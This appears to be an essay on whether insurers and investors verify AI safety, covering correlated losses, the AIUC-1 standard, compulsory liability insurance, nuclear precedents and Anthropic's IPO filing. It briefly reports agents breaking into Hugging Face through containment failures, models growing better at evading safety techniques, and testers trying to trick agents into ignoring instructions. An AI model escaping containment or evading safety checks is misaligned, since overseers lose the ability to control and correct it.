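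Some of the evidence for these failures is weaker than it looks. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS says that one kind of failure, "a system confidently generating false content", cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup $25 million and Anthropic $1.5 billion. But the three cases have little in common, since Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, criminals used faked video to defraud Arup, and Anthropic settled a copyright case over books it had used. An insurer would put these risks in different policies and price them separately.

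CSIS also points to a table in the Geneva report that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, which CSIS presents as a sign that insurers are retreating. But Jia and colleagues adapted the table from a fact sheet that the broker Aon produced in 2023, before the ISO exclusions existed. Most of the exclusions in the table also have little to do with AI. For example, an employment policy would not normally pay for a product recall, whatever caused it.

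The third failure, information asymmetry, bears most directly on verification, and the evidence for it is better. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market. It reported that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and that most answers were based on opinion instead of data. Jia and colleagues found that businesses that had had severe AI failures were keener to buy cover. If insurers can't tell these businesses from the rest, they have to charge everyone more, and careful customers may then drop out, a problem known as adverse selection.

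Insurers may not learn much about AI risk from questions borrowed from cyber insurance. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells data to underwriters and has an interest in this finding, but the general pattern is plausible because a firewall does not stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

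### One faulty model, a thousand claims

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen separately. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 0.2%, so $20 million is nearly always enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same model and that the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one.

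Most real cases fall between these two. If s is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, n is the number of policies and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Selling 1,000 policies reduces the uncertainty to about 3% of s with no correlation, but only to about 32% with a correlation of 0.1, and selling a million would hardly lower it further. Insurers can cap how much they cover on any one model or spread their customers across several. But there are only a few frontier developers, and deployers do not always know which model their suppliers use.

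Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the insurance industry cannot afford an error by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Cyber insurers already face a similar risk, though CSIS draws a sharper contrast, saying that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other user of the same software. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in a single day. The risk from frontier models may still be greater because deployers use them for so many kinds of work, and the claims could fall under several types of policy at once.

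Correlated losses also give an insurer a reason to organise the shared audit that business customers struggle to arrange. In the earlier example, a $5 million audit of one model would save each of 1,000 businesses $20,000. If those savings were avoided claims, an insurer that covered 250 of the businesses would break even if it paid for the whole audit, and one that covered 500 would gain $5 million. Rival insurers would benefit too, but a large insurer might pay for the audit anyway. The remaining obstacle is that the insurer's customers are deployers, whose contracts do not entitle them or their insurer to inspect the developer's model.

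### What cover can the developers get?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had, with Aon's help, secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying the report, adds that another source put the figure significantly lower and that everyone agreed it fell far short of the possible losses. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that California sets as the threshold for a catastrophe.

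*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. It also reports that the company disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A low coverage limit reduces both the developer's protection and the insurer's reason to check. The $2 million check described earlier was worth running because it halved a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. An insurer that owes at most $300 million would expect to save only half a percent of that, or $1.5 million, so it would not pay for the check. The check would be worth paying for only if the limit exceeded $400 million. Several insurers usually share cover of this size, and one with a tenth of the $300 million would expect to save only $150,000.

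### What the specialists cover and test

There is now a small market for the AI cover that ordinary insurers are removing. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A premium of a few hundred dollars cannot pay for an inspection, so any close checking must be limited to the most expensive policies.

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold its aiSure cover since 2018 to both AI providers and companies that use AI. Its experts examine the system and estimate its error rate, which determines the price. The insurer and the customer then agree on a target. If the system does worse, the policy pays for the customer's resulting losses without requiring a lawsuit. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. This method suits a narrow task with a measurable right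 answer. It would be much harder to agree on an error rate for a model that can write software, give medical advice and negotiate with suppliers.

Armilla sells policies on behalf of the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, with limits of up to $25 million. The policies cover legal costs and damages when an AI system performs worse than expected, invents facts or breaks regulations. Armilla began as a testing company and assesses a system before covering it. Most of the money at risk belongs to the syndicates, which have to trust Armilla's assessments.

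CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Customers can now see more clearly what is covered, but clarifying a policy does not involve testing anyone's model.

In January 2026, Testudo launched an insurance policy for medium-sized and large companies that build other firms' generative AI into their work. It covers claims over false output, copyright, defamation, injury, property damage and leaked data. Testudo tracks AI lawsuits to help estimate the risk, but according to Big "I", it promised not to carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits". A company can therefore buy the cover without anyone having tested the AI system it uses. Before the launch, Testudo said it would not yet cover AI developers or companies that customise a foundation model.

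An earlier product from AXA XL has the opposite gap, because it may offer nothing to a business that only uses ChatGPT. Jia and colleagues describe it as an addition to the company's cyber policies that covers contaminated training data, missing usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but mainly for businesses that develop and deploy their own generative models.

### AIUC-1, a standard tied to a policy

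The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, comes closest to the fire-insurance model. It offers each customer up to $50 million of cover if the customer is certified under AIUC-1, a standard it developed for AI agents. According to CSIS, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has been a policyholder since February 2026.

AIUC-1 groups its requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A company must name the people responsible for its agent, log what the agent does, plan for failures and vet its suppliers, including the developer of the underlying model. Outside testers try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, measure how often it invents facts, and check whether it takes actions it should not, such as refunding money to the wrong person. The society requirements include safeguards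 against using the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a one-year certificate. Schellman, which also certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, was the first firm accredited. Every quarter, outside testers repeat the technical tests and AIUC revises the standard.

For the regional bank with the refund chatbot, this would be far more useful than ISO 42001, which does not require anyone to attack the chatbot and count its mistakes. The quarterly tests would also catch some changes in the model, although the bank could run an untested version for nearly three months if the developer updated the model the day after a test.

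AIUC-1 still reveals little about the frontier model. The testers examine the bank's agent from outside, with the bank's instructions and filters in place. Their tests might show that the refund chatbot declines to discuss pathogens, but not what the model could do without its safeguards, whether an intruder could steal its weights, or how the developer uses it internally. On those points, the bank can only vet its supplier by reading the same documents the developer sends everyone else.

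AIUC writes the standard and also sells the insurance that depends on it. A loose standard would attract more customers, as it would for a verifier that developers choose themselves, but it would also lead to more claims. How much the risk of claims restrains AIUC depends on how much of the losses it bears itself and how much the insurers behind it bear.

### Does insurance reduce risk?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that insurers can sometimes do a regulator's work better than the regulator. They say insurers often have better information because they see claims from thousands of customers, and better incentives because they pay for mistakes. An insurer can also change a price or a condition at the next renewal, while a legislature may take years.

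Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do this less often than the theory predicts. It is expensive for an insurer to find out which precautions work, and rivals can copy what it learns. Customers can leave after a year and take the benefit of any safety advice with them. Insurers also cannot reward precautions they cannot observe, and they may have little need to reduce losses if they can raise prices instead.

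Optimists about insurance can cite American anaesthesia. Starting in 1985, the profession's national society studied insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and found that breathing problems were a leading cause of severe injury. Anaesthetists adopted new monitoring standards, and deaths and premiums fell. But the society ran the study, not the insurers, and it had thousands of similar claims to work with.

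Cyber insurance is the closer comparison because the technology also changed quickly and attackers adapted to defences. It began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits, and took about 20 years to mature. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that it largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and on how much they covered, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals.

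Insurers have had some success in getting companies to reduce risk. After ransomware losses surged around 2020, insurers raised prices steeply, and many refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. That probably pushed many firms to adopt a useful precaution, though insurers acted only after heavy losses.

A lawsuit from that period shows how shallow the checking could be. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. The threat of cancellation may make other applicants more honest, but Travelers discovered the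 problem too late to prevent the attack.

Insurers could cover AI without making it safer. Abraham, who doubts that insurers regulate well, and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, their reasons are that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber. They may well be right, but if AI insurance follows the same course as cyber insurance, deployers will eventually be able to buy plenty of cover from insurers that know little about what they are covering.

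Insurers are most likely to improve deployers' everyday use of AI, where claims are frequent enough to learn from and tests like those in AIUC-1 are affordable. Catastrophic faults in frontier models lack nearly all the conditions that helped insurers with fires and cars. Claims are few, coverage limits are low, and the insurer usually has no contract with the developer. Insurers may also find it harder to get access to the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos, together with saturated public benchmarks, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

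Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, proposes a way around some of these obstacles in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The frontier developers would put their own money into a mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care whether its rivals were careful, and the insurer would have a contract with the companies it needed to inspect. But members would be judging competitors from whom they want to keep secrets, and with only about eight members, one very large loss could use up the fund.

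## Would compulsory insurance make insurers do the checking?

Insurers rarely inspect frontier developers, partly because they cover little of the harm a developer could cause. Some legal scholars would make liability insurance compulsory so that insurers have enough at stake to inspect developers.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for compulsory insurance in the AI Frontiers essay in which he criticised licensed verifiers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but insurers would judge the models themselves or hire evaluators to do it. They would base the price on the model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deployed it, and reassess the developer when it began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights. The developer would remain liable for the harm it caused.

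Suppose a verifier charges $2 million and misses a fault that later causes $200 million of damage. The verifier keeps its fee, though it may lose the client or its licence. An insurer that had sold the developer $300 million of cover and missed the same fault would owe the $200 million. It would also be liable until the policy ended, so it would have a reason to keep checking after the developer signed.

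However, the developer would still choose and pay its insurer, and because large losses are rare, a careless insurer could go years before suffering one. If the chance of a large claim is 1% a year, an insurer that charges too little and inspects nothing has a 90% chance of having no large claims in ten years. During that time it could take business from stricter rivals.

### The judgment-proof problem

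The law would have to compel developers to buy this cover because some of them have good reasons not to. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how people and companies behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, for example, will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, so they take too little care and may take up activities that are not worth the risk. Insurance is also a poor bargain for them, since seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

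Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society would like the injurer to minimise x + p(x)h, but the injurer minimises:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with assets of $100,000 who gains only $100 by reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution could cut the premium by $500. But if the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium stays the same and only the moral hazard remains. A law can therefore force a developer to buy a policy without giving anyone a reason to check the developer.

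Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a $20 billion judgment, which it treats as the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, most of the start-ups probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. This assessment uses financial data from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since.

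A developer that can pay $20 billion already has as much to lose as any insurer would, so the judgment-proof argument is weak for the richest companies unless a disaster would cost much more than that. For these companies, Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, mainly argues instead that founders who underestimate a danger are more likely to press ahead, that competition for market share rewards speed, and that rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. Insurance would charge optimistic founders every year for a remote risk they would otherwise ignore.

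### How a policy limit recreates the problem

Suppose an audit costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduces society's expected losses by $10 million, five times the cost of the audit. If the insurer's policy has a $300 million limit, like the one reported for OpenAI, the audit reduces its expected payout by only $0.3 million, so it will not pay for the audit. The limit affects the insurer as a lack of assets affects Shavell's injurer, because the insurer pays nothing for damage above $300 million.

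If C is the cost of a check and ΔP is the reduction in the chance of disaster, an insurer gains from paying for the check only if its limit M satisfies:

M > C / ΔP

In this case the limit would have to exceed $2 billion. A developer able to pay the other $9.7 billion of damage would gain by buying its own audit. But if the developer had only $1 billion to lose on top of its insurance, the audit would save it and the insurer a combined $1.3 million, which is less than the audit costs.

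Even a very rich developer would skip some worthwhile precautions against disasters that cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a $100 million precaution cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society's expected losses would fall by $1 billion, but those of a developer with $50 billion would fall by only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has.

### What nuclear power shows

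American nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of funding available after an accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
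| Retrospective charges | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Damage above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners bear all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release, must waive most of their legal defences. They pay the retrospective charges only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

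American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the private layer. Its engineers inspect the plants, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index.

The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the best-known government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums include profit and a margin for uncertainty, though, so some of that accuracy may have been luck.

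The evidence that insurers guarded against the worst accidents is weaker. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains the pool's inspections as a way to protect its assets when claims over workers' routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of loss. This fits the policy-limit example, since an insurer gains most by preventing losses within its own layer. No American accident has exhausted that layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

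After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. They had strong reasons to care about safety at one another's plants, because an accident at any reactor could trigger charges on all of them and turn the public against the whole industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to the operators' own property, requires its members to belong to INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts how INPO brought about the removal of a utility's two top executives by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The utility was Philadelphia Electric, whose Peach Bottom plant the NRC had already shut in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

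The Peach Bottom case shows how much private oversight relied on a public agency. The NRC licenses reactors, inspects them itself and can close them. It also makes the insurers' threats credible, because an operator that loses its compulsory cover can't legally keep running. Because all these bodies check the same plants, nobody can say how much the insurers contributed to the industry's safety record. Trout accepts that compulsory insurance would not fully replace regulation of AI.

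A compulsory insurance law for AI would need a penalty for developers without cover. If the penalty were a modest fine, a developer might pay it and carry on uninsured. If the law barred uninsured developers from training or releasing frontier models, insurers would in effect be issuing the licences that the US government declined to create in Executive Order 14409.

### Raising the amount at stake

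The most direct fix is to require more cover. Trout would make a few leading developers carry about $2 billion or more against named catastrophes, including those that ordinary policies exclude, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because that would let them comply without an outsider checking anything.

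Private insurers probably would not sell that much coverage. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, which is at least 20 times the nuclear rate. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as Dattani also proposes, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a compulsory pool if the developers did not.

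*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors put up cash and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the cash if a defined catastrophe occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* adds that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

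Weil favours sharing the largest losses among developers, as reactor owners do through the retrospective charges. But there are 95 reactors and only about eight frontier developers, so charging each developer $158 million would raise less than $1.3 billion. Covering the losses above the first $300 million in a $10 billion disaster would take about $1.2 billion from each developer.

With that much at stake, the $2 million audit becomes worthwhile for the eight together. If one of them had the audit, each would save only about $1.2 million in expectation, so none would pay the full $2 million alone. A mutual could fund the audit by charging each member $250,000, and the audit would save the members an expected $9.7 million in total.

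A mutual that covered every developer might still resist higher safety standards. Courts often judge negligence partly by what the rest of the industry does, so if one member adopted a safer practice, the other seven could look careless and the mutual could face more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The 2024 paper would apply strict liability to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, as with operators of nuclear plants.

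### Damages for near misses

Weil would also have courts award punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. Suppose a careless practice has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a near miss. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. To make the developer face that cost through near misses alone, the court would have to set damages at $100 million for each one:

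$10 million / 0.10 = $100 million

This amount fits within a $300 million policy. If an audit led the developer to end the practice, an insurer covering the damages would save about $10 million, so it would be willing to pay the $2 million. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators might have to change that rule to give the insurer this incentive.

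The size of the award would also depend on how likely the court thought the disaster had been. If a jury put the chance at 1% instead of 0.1%, the award for the same near miss would be $1 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that such estimates would vary widely, that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good precautions.

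### A state backstop priced by risk

Trout proposes instead that the government insure the losses that private insurers can't. For each large training run, developers would pay a compulsory fee based on the estimated risk of disaster. In nuclear power, the government based its indemnity fees on a reactor's maximum output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

The government would estimate the risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts would earn the most for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, an expert who expects the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own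 fee, and could spend the fees on safety research.

If the fee reflected the risk accurately, the developer in the example would save $9.7 million by having the audit. But the survey rewards experts for honest opinions, which may be wrong, and disasters are too rare to reveal a mistake the experts share. The experts could take the audit into account only if somebody told them what it had found. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the effective computing power used in training. Unless the fee also varied with precautions, a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by making the model safer.

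CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, modelled on Price-Anderson. Terrorism insurance is another model. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport saw its premium per dollar of cover rise more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses, and the scheme now covers up to $100 billion a year. The scheme helps keep cover available, but the government charges nothing in advance, so its share of the risk gives nobody a reason to take more care.

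### What insurers would struggle to price

Schwarcz and Wolff, who found in their study of cyber insurance that insurers' checks were shallow, doubt that insurers could tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any losses to study. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which gives a developer a reason to open its records. Trout's review of past catastrophes partly supports this view. Insurers mostly coped with dangers they had recognised, such as a reactor accident, but failed badly with those they had not considered, such as the rise in cyberattacks during the covid-19 pandemic.

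Insurers with little data would probably base premiums on crude measures such as a developer's size. These premiums might lead developers to release fewer models, but a developer that tested its models better would not pay less.

Having only eight customers makes the problem worse. If each paid an annual premium of 8% of the limit, eight policies of $2 billion would bring in $1.28 billion a year, so one full claim would use up about 19 months of premiums. The developers also use similar methods, so the same flaw could cause several claims at once.

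High premiums could also keep new companies out. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a large developer could afford and most start-ups could not. Shavell warns that compulsory cover can exclude people whose activities are worth the risk. But Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy when care affects the size of the harm instead of its probability. Trout suggests that if the law applied to smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity.

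No amount of compulsory insurance would cover the worst cases. Weil notes that covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, while Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Weil accepts that premiums would hardly reflect losses on that scale. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

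Weil also argues that many precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. This argument is convincing for protecting a model's weights, containing it during tests and monitoring what agents do. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face involved containment failures that could do far more damage with a more capable model. The argument is less convincing for tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Those tests prevent few everyday claims, so insurers would have little reason to pay for them unless the law required it.

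## Do investors check the safety of frontier models?

Shareholders have far more money at risk in a frontier developer than any insurer does. OpenAI's reported insurance had a limit of $300 million, while investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But few shareholders seem to inspect anything. They mostly rely on the company's disclosures and on their right to sue if those are false.

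### What shareholders stand to lose

A safety failure costs investors money only if it lowers the company's value, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw a model. Limited liability also caps their loss at what they paid for their shares. If a disaster bankrupts the developer, victims cannot collect the unpaid damages from shareholders.

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could add $20 billion to its value by releasing a model early, with a 0.5% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the release is bad for society. Shareholders would still expect to profit, because they can lose at most $1.5 trillion, which is an expected loss of $7.5 billion.

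The result can change for an investor with a diversified portfolio. Suppose a $300 billion pension fund has 2% of its money in this developer. The early release would add $80 million to the fund's stake. If the disaster wiped out that stake and took 10% off the fund's other investments, the fund would lose $35.4 billion. Its expected loss of $177 million is larger than the $80 million gain, so it should oppose the release, even though a shareholder invested only in the developer would support it.

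Checking also takes time, which is expensive for a company growing this fast. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $1.3 billion a week, and had committed to spend some $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company told investors that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

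### The checking that a share offering requires

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, must describe the material risks. Courts call a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, they weigh probability against magnitude, as in the Hand formula, but they measure magnitude by the effect on the company. A fault that would injure strangers without costing the company much may therefore not be material.

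SEC staff read the filing and can ask for clearer or fuller disclosure, but they do not test the product or vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. When the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, it allowed the sale to go ahead but did not certify anything about Claude. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comments no sooner than 20 business days after that date, so outsiders may learn from mid-December whether the staff asked about safety.

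Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 helps enforce these rules by letting people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This investigation is called due diligence. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court held that underwriters had to try to verify what the company's officers told them.

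Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83, including the underwriters' option, which comes to about $93.5 billion. An underwriter's liability is normally limited to the price of the shares it underwrote, which here averages about $4.3 billion per bank. With that much at stake, a bank can easily afford to hire technical experts.

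But the banks are guarding against a false prospectus, and a prospectus can be true even if the model is dangerous. If a developer accurately warns that its model might help someone build a weapon, section 11 does not require it to fix the model. The law therefore rewards developers for listing many frightening risks, whether or not anyone has measured them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's list of risk factors runs to 69,800 words, the longest in a comparison of technology offerings in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Meta's ran to 15,600. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It added that models increasingly carry out its safety research, so misaligned models used inside the company could undermine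 that research. Its models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The list also includes its warning about the limits of insurance.

Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's IPO filing is about AI's risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. California's transparency reports already provide some of this information, but members of the public cannot sue over a false report, whereas shareholders can sue over a false prospectus.

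*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) compares three versions of the most informative passage, which concerns Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

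Securities law gives companies a reason to make the first of these changes, because courts have found it misleading to describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic's lawyers, the banks or the SEC prompted the change. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public may have learned of it sooner because of the share offering. Investors still did not learn which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. They also could not tell what would follow, because the company was still "evaluating the implications" of a policy that Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary.

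### Did anyone outside the company check it?

An accounting firm must audit the annual accounts in a prospectus, but no rule requires a comparable audit of what a developer tells investors about its models. Rijo notes that even some of the financial figures, the results to 30 September, were unaudited.

The filing's claim about the pace of research has the clearest outside evidence of any claim in it. METR's assessment, which AP (2026) reported two weeks before trading began, is consistent with the company's decision about the threshold. But METR was not auditing the prospectus. The decision also rested on expectations, and METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

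The underwriters may have looked further by reading unredacted risk reports, interviewing safety staff or asking for test records, all under a duty of confidentiality. Banks' due diligence files usually become public only if somebody sues. An investor therefore can't tell whether a bank's expert examined the claims about alignment or a lawyer merely confirmed that the company believed them.

Section 11 extends liability to professionals, such as accountants, who consent to be named as having prepared or certified part of a registration statement. A developer could bring in a proper safety auditor by naming one in the same way. But the auditor might well refuse. In 2010 Congress removed an exemption that had protected credit rating agencies from this liability, and the agencies promptly withheld their consent. New public offerings of some asset-backed bonds stalled until SEC staff let issuers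 leave the ratings out. A small nonprofit like METR would have even more reason to decline.

### A protest and a volatile share price

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its initial public offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic through private markets, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which cites CNBC. That is a tiny share of the funds' roughly $300 billion, so Levine had little direct leverage. But owners this diversified are also the most exposed to harm outside the company. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution.

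On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that they included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

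The statement makes an accusation but reports no new test of a model. Outsiders can check parts of it. The Center objected that Anthropic had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirm that the older policy contained a commitment to pause.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. On 17 November, the company expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later, it priced 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) but fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI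 models to improve safety*, 2026). By 4 December, the shares stood about 45% above $83, according to another Fortune article that week.

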